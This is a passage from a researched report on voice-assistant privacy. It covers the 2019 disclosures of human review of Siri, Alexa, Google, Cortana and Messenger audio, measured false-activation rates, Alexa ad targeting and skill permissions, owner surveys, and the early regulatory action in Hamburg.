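Two weeks later The Guardian published an anonymous contractor's account of grading Siri recordings. The contractor reported "countless instances" of private discussions between doctors and patients, business deals, apparent crimes and sexual encounters. The Apple Watch and the HomePod, Apple's smart speaker, were the most frequent sources of accidental recordings. Siri often mistook the sound of a zip for its wake phrase, and a watch could start listening when it detected a raised arm followed by speech. Some of the watch's clips lasted 30 seconds. Staff could report an accidental activation as a technical problem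 but had no procedure for sensitive content.

This account rests on one person's memory, without leaked audio. A second former contractor remembered clips that lasted a few seconds and occasionally contained personal data, but were mostly ordinary commands, according to IAPP's *Former contractor offers details on listening to Siri recordings*. Both accounts could be right. If one clip in 500 were private, someone grading 1,000 clips a shift would hear about 40 private conversations a month, even though 99.8% of the clips were ordinary.

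Apple told customers that it used Siri data to help the assistant understand them better, but it did not tell them that people listened to recordings. Customers could refuse only by turning Siri off. The omission was awkward because Apple had advertised that January with the slogan "what happens on your iPhone stays on your iPhone".

### Microsoft and Facebook, August 2019

A Microsoft contractor gave Motherboard internal documents, screenshots and audio from Skype's translation feature and from Cortana, Microsoft's voice assistant. Most of the clips lasted five to ten seconds. Some contained intimate conversations between couples, and the contractor had heard people speak their full addresses to Cortana. Some reviewers worked from home. Microsoft had told Skype users that it analysed sentences and automatic transcripts and verified translations, but not who or what verified them. A week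 later it confirmed that employees and vendors might listen, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft contractors reportedly listen to Skype phone sex calls* (2019). Former contractors also said they had frequently heard people using the Kinect, a camera and microphone accessory for the Xbox console. *Microsoft Listened to Xbox Players, Including Children, Contractors Say* (Morris, 2019) reported that children were among them.

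*Facebook Stops Recording Users' Audio, as Contract Transcriptionists Express Ethical Concerns* (Frier, 2019), published by Bloomberg, describes a case involving voice messages rather than a smart speaker. Facebook paid hundreds of contractors to check machine transcripts of the messages. The contractors did not know where the audio came from or why Facebook wanted it transcribed. Facebook said the affected users had opted in to having their Messenger voice chats transcribed, but it had not told them that a person might do part of the transcription. Its data policy described "systems" that "automatically process" communications and mentioned only unspecified vendors who helped to analyse how people used its products.

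None of the five companies had clearly told users that people might listen. Whether this counts as permission creep depends on when human review began. Apple's programme had probably existed for quite some time, according to MacRumors' *Apple Will Continue to Review Computer-Generated Siri Transcripts Regardless of Opt-In Status* (2019). If the companies had used reviewers from the start, they had exceeded their permission all along rather than widening it in or shortly before 2019.

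### How much a small fraction comes to

Amazon, Google and Apple all stressed how little audio human reviewers heard. Amazon described it as "an extremely small sample" but gave no number. Google said it was around 0.2% of all audio snippets. Apple told The Guardian in July that graders heard less than 1% of daily Siri activations, and in August it said they heard less than 0.2% of requests.

A share of 0.2% is one recording in 500. If a company chose recordings at random, someone who made one request a day would have about an even chance that a reviewer would hear at least one within a year. Someone who made ten a day could expect reviewers to hear about seven a year.

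The companies did not publish the totals needed to turn these percentages into numbers of clips, but the workers' accounts allow a rough guess. VRT NWS reported that thousands of people used Google's review tool. If 2,000 of them each transcribed 1,000 clips a week, they would hear about 100 million a year. That would be 0.2% of the total if Google received a billion clips a week, which is conceivable for an assistant on phones as well as speakers. At Amazon, 2,000 reviewers working at half the top speed that Bloomberg's sources described would hear a million clips in one shift. Reviewers could therefore hear a tiny share of all recordings and still hear a very large number of them, but a household cannot work out from either figure how many of its private conversations were included.

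### Three companies, three defaults

Amazon, Google and Apple faced much the same criticism within four months, and each chose a different default. The table shows what happened to audio from a customer who did nothing.

| Company | Before the reports | First response | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | Reviewers might hear it | Suspended review worldwide | No review of audio unless the user opts in |
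| Google | Reviewers might hear it if the user had let Google save recordings | Suspended review worldwide | No review until the user confirms that setting again |
| Amazon | Reviewers might hear it | Offered an opt-out | Reviewers might hear it unless the user opts out |

Apple suspended grading a week after The Guardian's report and apologised on 28 August. According to Mozilla, the opt-in arrived with the iPhone software update iOS 13.2. Apple promised that only its own employees would listen to audio from people who opted in, and that they would work to delete accidental recordings. But the opt-in covered only audio. MacRumors reported that Apple would continue to review computer-generated transcripts of everyone's requests, including those from customers who had not opted in.

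Google stopped human review of recordings in mid-July, according to the Irish privacy regulator. After regulators in Hamburg intervened, *Apple and Google Suspend Listening to Audio Recorded by Virtual Assistants* (Harding, 2019) reported that the suspension was worldwide by 2 August. In September Google added a warning about human reviewers to its audio setting. Existing users had to confirm the setting with the warning in view before Google would include their recordings. Mozilla says human review resumed that month, although Google's post described it only as still to come.

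Amazon never stopped manually reviewing recordings. On 2 August, GeekWire reported, it announced that customers who had opted out of having their recordings used for new features would now also be exempt from manual review. In April, Amazon had said that this opt-out did not prevent manual review. The company also added a sentence to the settings page saying that people might review recordings, which Business Standard reported it had not previously disclosed in its terms. The settings were on by default, Gadgets 360 noted, so only customers who went looking for the new explanation would see it.

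Amazon considered opting everyone out automatically but decided against it because human review was "critically important to making Alexa better", according to a GeekWire report summarised by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Amazon says its models need examples from diverse customers to cope with different accents, dialects and rooms. Volunteers may not be typical, so an assistant that learned only from them might serve everyone else worse. This is a serious argument, but Apple and Google accepted that risk and kept their assistants running. Neither has published how this affected accuracy. *Apple, Google, and Amazon May Have Violated Your Privacy* (Drozdiak and Turner, 2019) reported that a spokesman for the Hamburg regulator doubted that an opt-out was enough to make the processing lawful.

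All three companies said they needed human review, but two were willing to ask users for permission, so the technical need for listeners did not determine the default.

### Later testimony

Thomas Le Bonniec is the best-known reviewer to speak under his own name. He had a master's degree in sociology from the Sorbonne when a recruiter contacted him in March 2019 about a data analyst's job in Ireland, according to Whistleblower Network News. At Globe Technical Services, an Apple contractor, he listened to Siri recordings and transcribed them in English and French until he quit in protest that summer. "I disagreed from the first day with what I was supposed to do," he told Orr, in *Thomas Le Bonniec Tells His Whistleblower Story*.

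In May 2020 the former Apple contractor wrote to data protection authorities across Europe to complain that nobody was enforcing the law against Apple, Biometric Update reported in *Former Apple contractor blows whistle again over non-enforcement of privacy violation allegations*. Fudzilla's *Apple works in a moral and legal grey area* (2020) quotes his charge that large technology companies were "basically wiretapping entire populations". He had listened to thousands of recordings, some of them intimate or detailed enough to identify the speaker, according to a news report quoted in *French Siri Spying Lawsuit*. His account became the basis of a French human rights group's complaint in February 2025 and of a criminal investigation in France.

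Others can check Le Bonniec's name, employer and dates, which makes him a stronger witness than an anonymous source. But Fudzilla says he helped expose the programme, so his testimony may overlap with The Guardian's rather than add to it. A few months of clips in two languages also can't support a claim about entire populations, and he left before Apple changed its rules, so he has no direct knowledge of what its reviewers have heard since.

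A former Microsoft contractor reviewed audio from his home in Beijing, according to the security company Sophos. He said Microsoft's side sent new contractors their logins by unencrypted email, with the same password for everyone who joined in a given year. Sophos reported that Microsoft then moved the work to more secure sites, while Mozilla cites a spokesman as saying that the company had ended its grading programmes for Skype.

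La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group, published the testimony of a former Cortana transcriber in May 2018, almost a year before Bloomberg's report on Alexa. A forum post, *Microsoft contractors are listening to select Skype calls and Cortana recordings*, links to the testimony.

### Human review in 2026

Apple has kept its 2019 promise about audio, at least in its published terms. It asks users about sharing recordings when they set up a device, and stores their audio only if they agree. But Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*, dated February 2026, allows the company to keep everyone's transcripts for up to two years and to review some of them. Apple may keep the reviewed ones for longer. Apple has made requests harder to link to one another, because the random identifier attached to them now changes several times an hour. In 2019 it kept the data linked to a device's identifier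 for six months.

Apple's *Improve Siri and Dictation & Privacy*, dated October 2026, states that if a user opts in, reviewers may see the names of the user's contacts and installed apps when they are relevant to the request. This partly supports the account of the anonymous contractor who said in 2019 that recordings arrived with contact details and app data. Only Apple employees may listen to audio. Apple's *Turn Improve Siri & Dictation on or off* states that "graders" may review other samples, but does not say that they are Apple employees.

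A HomePod takes its setting from the iPhone or iPad used to set it up, so one person's answer on that device determines whether Apple may store and review what other people say to the speaker.

Amazon still has people review a sample of Alexa use by default. In its American privacy answers, Amazon describes this as a sample of "interactions" with Alexa and says the review includes checking whether Alexa's replies were accurate and "properly personalized". The British version refers only to a sample of "requests". The wider American wording suits the new Alexa, whose replies draw on stored information about the user. A reviewer may need to see some of that information to judge whether a reply was properly personalised. Customers can still exclude their voice recordings from review, but a conversation with Alexa now also includes typed messages and Alexa's own replies, which are not voice recordings.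 Google also continues human review in its Gemini apps.

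## What laboratory measurements of the devices found

To measure how often speakers record by mistake, which the leaked clips could not show, researchers have tested them from the outside.

A smart speaker is hard to inspect because its maker keeps the software secret and encrypts the data it sends. But when the speaker records, its light comes on and it sends a burst of data through the home router. Amazon and Google also add the recording to a history that customers can view. Researchers can therefore play hours of television to a speaker, log these signs of recording, and check the subtitles to see whether anyone said the wake word. Television provides many different voices, and researchers can replay the same dialogue.

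Researchers need another method to study advertising, because companies process the data on their own servers, where outsiders can't observe it. They set up several test accounts, use a speaker differently with each one, and compare the ads that the accounts receive.

### Two experiments on false activations

Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020), in *When Speakers Are All Ears*, tested seven speakers: a Google Home Mini, an Apple HomePod, a Harman Kardon Invoke running Microsoft's Cortana, and four of Amazon's small Echo Dots. They put the speakers in a cabinet and played 134 hours of audio from 12 Netflix shows at about the volume of a casual conversation. They played everything twice in the United States in November 2019 and twice in Britain the following January, for a total of 536 hours. Whenever a camera recorded a speaker lighting up, the team searched the subtitles from 20 seconds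 before to 20 seconds after, and discarded the activation if the subtitles contained the wake word.

In the American tests, the Invoke activated by mistake at 54 different moments in the shows, a second-generation Echo Dot set to the wake word "Echo" at 53, and the HomePod at 51. These were the three highest counts, each equal to about 0.4 false activations per hour of television, or one every two and a half hours. The paper's most prominent figure, 0.95 an hour, is the Echo Dot's rate for a single show, *Riverdale*, or about ten activations in 11 hours.

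In February 2020 Dubois and colleagues published preliminary findings of 1.5 to 19 mistaken activations a day, and The Independent put the 19 in a headline. That figure assumed 24 hours of uninterrupted television. The team replaced it that July after improving its analysis. By the final figures, the worst speakers would activate by mistake about ten times in 24 hours.

Schönherr and colleagues tested 11 speakers from eight manufacturers in a soundproof chamber, with a loudspeaker about a metre away and a light sensor taped over each speaker's indicator light. They used 13 sets of English audio, each 24 hours long, from television shows, news programmes and speech recognition datasets. They played each set twice and replayed the audio that triggered each apparent false activation ten times to confirm it. Two people then checked that nobody had said the wake word or a related word, such as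 "Amazonian". The table shows the results for the English wake words.

| Wake word | False activations in 312 hours of audio | Average per 24 hours | Example of a sound mistaken for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cortana | 198 | 15.2 | "Montana" |
| Alexa | 100 | 7.7 | "a lesson" |
| Computer (Amazon) | 80 | 6.2 | "commuter" |
| Amazon | 67 | 5.2 | a ringing phone |
| Echo (Amazon) | 43 | 3.3 | "Eddard" |
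| OK Google | 23 | 1.8 | "OK, cool" |
| Hey Siri | 9 | 0.7 | "a city" |

The two experiments produced very different results for some speakers. The HomePod activated by mistake about 13 times as often per hour in the first experiment as in the second. A third-generation Echo Dot listening for "Alexa" did so more often in the second. Dubois and colleagues measured at most 0.18 activations an hour, even with the show that triggered it most, while Schönherr and colleagues measured an average of 0.32.

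The two studies' results differ partly because of their methods. Most of the false activations that Dubois and colleagues found occurred in fewer than a quarter of their repetitions. Schönherr and colleagues kept only the sounds that set off the speaker again on replay, which would exclude many such cases. The studies also used different shows and speaker software. A speaker therefore has no single false activation rate that holds in every home.

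The way people talk also affects how often the devices activate by mistake. *Narcos* caused the most false activations per word, mainly through Spanish dialogue and unclear English. Dubois and colleagues suggest that people who speak English unclearly or are far from the device may face a greater risk of accidental recording. Schönherr and colleagues found no noteworthy difference between male and female voices.

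### How long the recordings last

Half of the HomePod's false activations lasted at least 4 seconds, and a tenth lasted at least 10. A tenth lasted at least 9 seconds on the Google Home Mini and at least 8 on the Echo Dot set to "Echo". Speech in the shows averaged about 22 words per 10 seconds, enough for a name and a diagnosis. Dubois and colleagues also saw a few activations of up to 43 seconds, but each happened in only one experiment, and they treated these as outliers.

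After a speaker activates, the company's servers check for the wake word again and can cut a false activation short, so a device with frequent false activations may still have mostly brief ones. Schönherr and colleagues found that the servers also accepted the false wake word in about half of all cases, though the share varied by wake word. Cortana had by far the most false activations, but Microsoft's servers accepted only about 4% of them. Most of the rejected ones would have ended within about two seconds.

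### A year in one household

Suppose a household has one second-generation Echo Dot set to "Echo", and the speaker hears three hours of conversation or television a day. At 0.4 false activations an hour, that makes 1.2 a day:

1.2 × 365 = 438 recordings a year

About 44 of them would last 8 seconds or more.

This calculation depends on several assumptions:

- **Hours of speech.** Three hours a day is a guess. Eight hours would give 1,168 recordings a year.
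- **Type of speech.** Family conversation may set off the speaker more or less often than scripted dialogue does.
- **Recording.** Every false activation produces a recording. This is nearly true of Amazon's and Google's speakers, since at least 96% of the activations that Dubois and colleagues detected appeared both on camera and in the companies' histories.
- **Repetition.** The rate of 0.4 counts every moment that set off the speaker in either of two playings, but divides by the length of only one. A household hears each conversation once, so the total could be as low as 219.

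Schönherr and colleagues tested the same wake word on a newer Echo Dot, and their count would give about 150 recordings a year. For a HomePod that hears the same three hours a day, the two experiments give roughly 32 and 416 recordings a year. This evidence supports only a rough estimate of tens to hundreds a year.

These figures describe speakers and software from 2019 and 2020, and Google added a control for the Assistant's sensitivity in April 2020. Some sounds that had set off the Echo Dots in November 2019 rarely did so three months later, which suggests that Amazon's detector may have been learning from false activations. Both experiments predate Alexa+ and Gemini on home speakers, so their rates should not be applied to either. A new test would also have to cover the accidental recordings that Follow Up Mode can cause.

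### Do speakers record everything?

The measurements show that smart speakers do not normally record everything around them. If false activations last five seconds on average, a speaker that has 0.4 of them an hour records by mistake for about two seconds an hour.

A speaker that recorded secretly would also need to send the audio somewhere. Dubois and colleagues left their speakers idle for a week and measured the background traffic. The Echo Dots never sent more than 8.9 kilobytes a second to the server that receives their recordings, while even a short question produced a peak of at least 15.5. During the television tests, the camera footage matched the traffic for every false activation of the Google Home Mini and for about 95% or more of the Echo Dots'. They found no evidence of constant recording or of secret wake words. This fits what Schönherr and colleagues saw in their Echo's decrypted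 traffic.

The evidence is weaker for the HomePod. Its idle traffic sometimes exceeded the traffic from a real request, so Dubois and colleagues could not use traffic to identify recordings, and Apple offered no history to check. Amazon and Google's histories were slightly incomplete, missing four activations that the camera detected. In three of these cases, the network traffic suggested that the speaker had sent audio.

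In 2017, however, a fault caused some Google Home Mini speakers to record almost constantly and send the audio to Google's servers. Dubois and colleagues cite this case as one reason for their research. Tests of a few working speakers can show that those models did not normally record constantly, but they cannot rule out a fault in other speakers.

A speaker can also send information about a household without recording it. To stop television advertisements from waking an Echo, Amazon stores a small set of audio fingerprints on the device, mostly of its own current commercials. Schönherr and colleagues found that their Echo periodically reported to Amazon which fingerprints it had matched. They warned that Amazon could use these reports to profile what a household watches, but did not find that it had done so.

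### Whether requests to Alexa shape advertising

*Tracking, Profiling, and Ad Targeting in the Alexa Echo Smart Speaker Ecosystem* (Iqbal, Bahrami and colleagues, 2022) found that a deliberate request to Alexa can lead to related advertisements, so an advertisement that matches something a person has said at home is not proof of eavesdropping.

The team created nine fictional customers, each with an Amazon account, an Echo and an interest, such as fashion, pets or dating. For each customer, they installed the 50 most-reviewed skills in the matching category and used a computer voice to speak the sample commands. A tenth customer had an Echo but used no skills. The team then visited popular websites while logged in to each Amazon account. Many websites auction their advertising space as a page loads, and the team chose sites where the bids were visible in the browser. Advertisers tend to bid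 more for visitors they know something about.

Installing the skills made no clear difference to the bids, but using them did. The median bid for the pet owner was five times that for the customer without skills, and bids were significantly higher for six of the nine fictional customers. The paper also reports bids "as much as 30×" higher, but that figure compares the highest bids for the health and fitness customer with the average for the customer without skills, and the overall difference between those two customers could have been chance.

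Amazon's own files gave more direct evidence. When the researchers requested the data it held on the accounts, Amazon listed "Fashion" and "Beauty & Personal Care" among the fashion customer's advertising interests. But it returned no interests for six of the nine customers, and it listed electronics and DIY tools for the health and fitness customer.

The experiment examined which skills people used and what they asked for, not whether accidental recordings affect advertising. Iqbal and colleagues state that Amazon did not directly use voice recordings to target advertisements. Encryption prevented them from reading what the Echo sent, but they could see that nearly all the skills contacted Amazon and only 31 of the 450 contacted outside companies. They concluded that Amazon played a crucial, and perhaps the only, role in the targeting.

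These results help fill the gap in Amazon's published record on advertising. Iqbal and colleagues found no mention of advertising in two Alexa privacy pages archived in September and October 2022, after they had released their findings. Amazon later updated both pages to say that it used Alexa interactions to target advertisements. Amazon had therefore been doing this before the pages disclosed it, although the experiment cannot show when the practice began.

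### What skills asked for

Skills can also collect personal information themselves. In January 2020 Lentzsch, Shah and colleagues, in *Hey Alexa, is this Skill Safe?*, gathered data on 90,194 skills from Amazon's stores in seven countries. A skill needs the customer's permission to get details from their Amazon account. Only 1,464 of the 58,725 skills in the American store, or 2.5%, requested any permission. The most common requests were for a postcode (492 skills) and the device's full address (446).

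Skills can bypass the permission system by asking users for their data aloud. Lentzsch and colleagues confirmed 169 skills that obtained names, email addresses, phone numbers or locations without the official permission, nearly all of them by voice, and they describe this count as a minimum. About 60% of these skills had no privacy policy, which Amazon required only of skills that used certain official permissions. Even among skills that requested personal data officially, 23.3% did not fully disclose that data in a privacy policy. This figure includes about 100 skills whose policy the researchers could not open.

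Amazon had meanwhile made skills easier to start. Customers originally had to enable each one in the app or online. From 2016 they could do so by voice, and since mid-2017 Alexa has enabled a skill automatically when someone says its name. Customers still have to approve access to account details. But this is permission creep through convenience, because an outside developer can now receive a request from a customer who never chose that developer.

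The customer may also get the wrong skill, because names need not be unique. In the American store, 81 skills used the name "space facts". Lentzsch and colleagues published two skills with the same name, one of which asked users where they lived, and Alexa picked that one for all three of their new test accounts. They also published skills under the company names Microsoft, Samsung and Ring. After getting a trip planner approved, they changed it to ask for phone numbers, which did not trigger a new review. These tests exposed weaknesses, but the researchers found no systematic malicious use of similar-sounding names.

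Amazon told Threatpost (2021) that it reviews skills before approving them and continually monitors those in use, and that it blocks or quickly deactivates any that break its rules. The researchers' skills passed the review, which suggests the review is unreliable. The experiment was a weaker test of the monitoring, because the team removed any skill that might invade users' privacy as soon as Amazon approved it.

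## What owners knew and what they chose

Few owners changed their speakers' settings. That could mean they accepted what the companies did, but only if they knew about it and thought they could refuse.

### What owners knew about their recordings

In February 2019, two months before the first reports about human review, Malkin, Deatrick and colleagues surveyed 116 American owners of Amazon and Google speakers for *Privacy Attitudes of Smart Speaker Users* (2019). To make people think about real recordings, the team had them install a browser extension that fetched their history from Amazon or Google. It played each person five of their own recordings, chosen at random, and displayed questions about each one. The researchers could not hear the recordings.

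Of the owners, 48% knew that the companies kept recordings indefinitely, 46% thought they kept them only temporarily or not at all, and the rest were unsure. Another question showed that 56% did not know they could look through their past recordings online. Of the 51 who did know, 34 had looked through them occasionally and three did so regularly, mostly out of curiosity or to find out why the assistant had misunderstood them. Only 28 of the 116 owners knew they could delete recordings there, and nine had ever done so.

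Owners said that more than 10% of the recordings in their archives were unintentional, even though the extension had already screened out those that the assistant recognised as invalid.

### Which uses they accepted

Most owners did not consider their recordings sensitive. About 72% had never had a privacy concern about their speaker, and owners would have deleted only about a quarter of the recordings they heard. But they objected to some of the ways a company might use those recordings. The table shows the share of recordings, not of people, for which owners found each practice unacceptable.

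| What the company might do with the recording | Owner found it unacceptable |
|---|---|
| Have a computer check it for quality | 15% |
| Have an employee check it for quality | 31% |
| Keep it forever | 47% |
| Use it for the company's own promotional offers | 49% |
| Use it for features powered by other companies | 50% |
| Use it for other companies' promotional offers | 65% |

Amazon kept recordings forever by default at the time, and its employees were already checking some of them. Public concern grew after the news reports that year. The share of American adults who were moderately or very concerned about smart speakers and privacy rose from 46% in January 2019 to 53% a year later, according to *Privacy concerns rise significantly* (2020) by the trade site Voicebot.

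The objection to outside companies also appears in China. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy across the boundary*, surveyed 412 people about home voice assistants and interviewed 40 of them. Perceived risk jumped when data left the home and again when they passed from the provider to a third party, rather than rising evenly as they travelled further. A promise to anonymise the data did little to reassure people about third parties, largely because they doubted that anyone would honour it.

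These attitudes concern two of the four questions for judging a change: who receives the data and what they use it for. Someone may be content for Amazon to keep a song request and still object when an advertiser benefits from it, so agreeing to the first use is weak evidence of agreeing to the second.

### Why people bought speakers and ignored the controls

In the summer of 2017, Lau, Zimmerman and Schaub asked 17 smart speaker users to keep a diary for a week and then interviewed them at home (*Alexa, Are You Listening?*, 2018). For comparison, they interviewed 17 people who had considered buying a speaker and decided against it for reasons other than price alone.

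The users bought speakers for convenience or because they liked new gadgets. Fifteen put the speaker in one of the busiest parts of the home, where it would hear them best, and nobody mentioned privacy as a reason for where it stood. Many said they had nothing to hide, or that storing everything a speaker heard would take too much space. They also trusted Amazon or Google, usually because of good experiences with the companies' other products.

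Nine of the non-users saw too little use for a speaker, and eight objected on privacy grounds. Most of those eight did not trust the companies to follow their terms of service, and one pointed out that the companies could change the terms at any time, which Amazon's terms allow.

Hardly any of the users used the privacy controls. Eleven knew about the mute button, but only two used it, one of them mainly to stop a child from playing with the speaker. Both doubted that it switched off the microphones. Four users said that walking over to press a button defeated the purpose of a hands-free device. When asked how they would stop the speaker from listening, nine thought first of unplugging it.

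Fifteen of the 17 people knew that they could review their recordings, a far higher share than in the 2019 survey, perhaps because so many were early adopters. Eleven had looked through their recordings, mainly for amusement, but only one had deleted any. Six had noticed accidental activations during the study or before, and found them funny.

The users did want some control. Several asked for something like a browser's private mode, so they could tell the speaker in advance not to save the next few requests. Others tried to mute the speaker by voice during the interview, which did not work. To use the existing controls, they had to walk to the device or search an app afterwards, even though they used the speaker's other features by voice.

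### Trade-off or resignation

One explanation for this inaction is that people consider the service useful enough to accept a small risk. The 2019 survey offers some support, since everyone who knew how to delete recordings but had never done so gave much the same reason, that there was nothing worth deleting. If most owners feel this way, the companies' defaults did them little harm.

The other explanation is "digital resignation", in which people want to control what companies know about them but feel unable to. Draper and Turow (2019) consider this a rational response to surveillance, and argue in *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation* that routine corporate practices encourage it. Amazon could have encouraged such resignation in 2025 when it withdrew local processing from the customers who had chosen it.

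The idea grew out of an earlier telephone survey of 1,506 American internet users, which Turow, Hennessy and Draper reported in *The Tradeoff Fallacy* (2015). They asked whether three exchanges of data for benefits were fair, such as a shop building a picture of its customers to serve them better. Only 4% agreed with all three, and 21% accepted trade-offs on a looser measure that averaged the answers. Yet 43% said they would let a supermarket collect information about their purchases in return for discounts. Of that group, 57% were resigned, while 32% accepted trade-offs even on the looser measure.

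This is good evidence that resignation is common, but weaker evidence that it makes people give up their data. More than half of all respondents were resigned, so we would expect most people who took the discounts to be resigned even if resignation had no effect on their choice. Turow and colleagues found no statistical relationship between being resigned and accepting or refusing discounts. More surprisingly, they found that the people who knew most about marketers' practices were more likely to be resigned, which suggests that telling people more would not by itself lead them to act.

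The two explanations are hard to separate in the speaker interviews. Lau and colleagues counted 11 users who knowingly gave up some privacy for convenience. The two who had thought hardest about it were also the most resigned. One had gone to great lengths to avoid the big technology companies, until "it was just too much to fight, and I just gave up". Others were comfortable with the exchange, including a man who thought convenience had won out over privacy and said he was "okay" with that. Of the remaining six users, five avoided thinking about the subject and one had never connected speakers with privacy.

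That last user points to a third explanation, which is that some owners had never heard of the practice and so could not weigh it up. In the 2019 survey, 24% of the owners said they now intended to protect their privacy because of something they had learned from the survey itself.

### What evidence would separate them

The number of people who use a setting, such as Amazon's figure of less than 0.03% for local processing, cannot settle the question, because it would be low under all three explanations. AIhub's *Everything you say to an Alexa speaker will now be sent* (2025) reports that Alexa customers who refuse storage lose voice ID, and with it personal features such as their own calendar events. Someone who leaves saving on may want those features, or may think that refusing is pointless, and the setting alone doesn't show which.

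An experiment could do better. Suppose a company divided its customers at random into four groups and counted how many in each stopped it from saving their recordings:

- The first group receives nothing and shows how many people act anyway.
- The second receives a plain message that the company keeps recordings, with directions to the existing setting.
- The third receives the same message with a button that stops the saving at once and costs them no features.
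- The fourth also receives an independent auditor's confirmation that the button works.

If many more people acted in the second group than in the first, ignorance had been holding them back. A similar increase in the third group would suggest that the effort or the lost features had deterred them. An increase in the fourth would suggest that they had doubted refusing would achieve anything, which is close to resignation. If few people acted even in the fourth group, the trade-off explanation would seem right for most of them. The company should also ask everyone beforehand whether they want more control and whether they think they can get it. If resignation is the explanation, people who want control but feel powerless should respond most to the auditor's confirmation.

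Participants in several studies had doubts of this kind. Two of the 17 speaker users muted their devices but did not trust the mute button, and the Chinese participants did not believe promises of anonymity. Young people in the focus groups for *Convenience vs. Control* (2026) worried about whether companies saved their voices. They had also seen ads related to what they said to an assistant, and took these as evidence that companies were sharing their conversations.

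### People who never set a permission

A speaker records everyone, but only the person who controls it can give or refuse permission through its settings. In the 2019 survey, 32% of the recordings were mainly of someone else in the household and 4% were of a guest. At least 7% were of children. The median participant had 1,850 recordings available to the extension. At those rates, about 680 of them would be mainly of other people, including at least 125 of children.

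Owners were more protective of children and guests than of themselves. Of those who wanted to delete at least one recording, 13.5% gave a child's voice as a reason, and about 8% mentioned guests. Often the words were harmless, but the owner objected to the recording being stored at all. One participant was "kind of shocked" to hear their son's voice, and another said children were too young to understand or consent. Malkin and colleagues suggest that privacy settings might work better if people were asked to choose on behalf of others.

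Owners who were concerned for other people did not often talk to them about the recordings. Of the roughly 20 owners who had come across recordings of other people in their history, four had discussed one with the person recorded, and three of those cases involved children.

The recordings also give the owner power over everyone else in the home. One man in the 2017 interviews checked what his house sitters had asked the speaker while he was away, which he admitted was "a little voyeuristic". A parent wanted to keep their children's requests forever, like baby photographs. Neither meant harm, but Lau and colleagues warn that an abusive partner could use the same history to monitor someone. A quarter of the owners in the 2019 survey would have been uncomfortable if others in the household reviewed their requests. People without access to the settings may well mind more, but the survey included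 only people who controlled a speaker.

A guest has even fewer options than a family member. Only the owner's account can delete a recording or change a default, so a guest who objects has to ask the owner, mute someone else's device or stop talking. Explanations based on trade-offs or resignation barely apply to guests, because nobody offered them convenience in return for being recorded.

### Owners and generative assistants

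There is still little research on people who own the new generative assistants. *Understanding U.S. Users' Security and Privacy Transparency Needs for Consumer-Facing Generative AI* (2026), for example, drew on interviews with 21 people, three of whom used Alexa+. The largest relevant study is *Alexa, Do Not Say That in Front of my Boss!* (2026), by Warin, Tang and colleagues, who surveyed 944 speaker owners in Germany and Singapore in 2025. It concerns what assistants reveal aloud rather than what they record. Such disclosures become a bigger problem as assistants gain access to calendars and messages and begin to speak unprompted.

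Participants imagined everyday scenes and chose the reply they would want from the speaker. When asked to pay the children's allowance, for instance, the speaker could confirm the transfer, state the amount, or read out the amount and the account numbers. The researchers varied the topic, the place, and whether the owner was alone or with a partner, friend, coworker or boss. Some scenes involved a white lie, such as claiming to have plans on Friday when the calendar was empty.

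Circumstances predicted people's choices far better than their general concern about privacy did. The odds of choosing a more revealing reply were 30% lower with a boss in the room than with a partner, even after the researchers allowed for how close the participant felt to each person. The odds fell by 59% when a reply could expose a lie. The Singapore participants expressed slightly more concern about privacy than the Germans but chose more revealing replies.

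Warin and colleagues also gave the scenes to three language models, all now superseded. The models usually chose discreet replies, but could still reveal the user's private information when they wrote their own. In one scene, the user declined a companion's offer to pay for a meal, saying they could afford it. DeepSeek's model replied that, given the state of the user's account, it might be prudent to accept.

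These results suggest that a single setting chosen during setup is inadequate for an assistant that knows a great deal about its user, because the right answer depends on who is in the room. But the participants were choosing for imaginary scenes, and the researchers acknowledge that people may behave differently in real ones.

Studies of assistants' memory suggest that users still have the gaps in knowledge seen in 2019. Shuning Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 users of language models that retrieve stored information about them. Many had an incomplete idea of how the memory worked, and they wanted to be able to review, edit and delete what it stored. In a survey for *REMORA* (2026), a voice assistant that helps people remember things, 92% were concerned about a system that keeps their conversations,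 but 64% would accept one that listened with their consent. The developers conclude that people will accept such a system only if they have control over it. The results are also consistent with people disliking the idea but expecting to go along with it anyway.

### Why surveys cannot predict behaviour under another default

Surveys are a good way to find out what people know. If an owner wrongly believes that Amazon deletes recordings after answering a request, a survey can reveal the mistake without tracking what the owner does later. Surveys can also show which uses people object to, within the limits of the sample. The 2019 survey recruited participants through an online marketplace for small paid tasks and required them to install unfamiliar software, which probably put off the most cautious. It also included no one who had refused to buy a speaker for privacy reasons.

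When Malkin and colleagues asked about a setting that would automatically delete recordings after a period the user chose, 78% said they would probably turn it on. Among those who wanted a fixed limit, the median was 28 days. The researchers caution that people may overestimate how readily they would adopt a hypothetical tool. Soon after the survey, Google announced automatic deletion with a choice of 3 or 18 months. The researchers expected it to make little difference unless Google turned it on by default.

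People answering a survey question have to make a choice, while a real setting has a default that takes effect whether or not anyone looks at it. Suppose 80% of a company's customers have saving turned on when it is the default, and 10% turn it on after the company switches it off for everyone. Most customers would have followed the default both times, yet a survey could have found the same attitudes before and after the change. Measuring how many people follow the default requires counts of actual settings from before and after a switch such as Google's in August 2020.

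## What regulators and courts established

Default settings determine what happens to most customers' recordings, but regulators and courts can overrule those settings. From 2019, they examined whether Amazon, Apple and Google had the right to make, keep and use the recordings.

Most of the American cases have produced allegations and settlements rather than findings. A settlement ends a case without a decision on who was right, and the company usually denies wrongdoing. Apple's $95 million settlement and Google's $68 million settlement therefore don't show that either company broke the law. European regulators have gone further in explaining what they think the law requires, though companies can still dispute their interpretation in court.

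### Hamburg and Google's reviewers

Johannes Caspar, Hamburg's data protection commissioner, was the first regulator to act. A few weeks after VRT NWS reported on the leaked Google recordings in July 2019, he began proceedings to stop Google's human review. He used the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law on personal data that took effect in May 2018. Under the GDPR, a multinational company deals mainly with one lead regulator, in the EU country where it has its main base, which for Google is Ireland. Another country's regulator can step in when a case is urgent, but for no more than three months.

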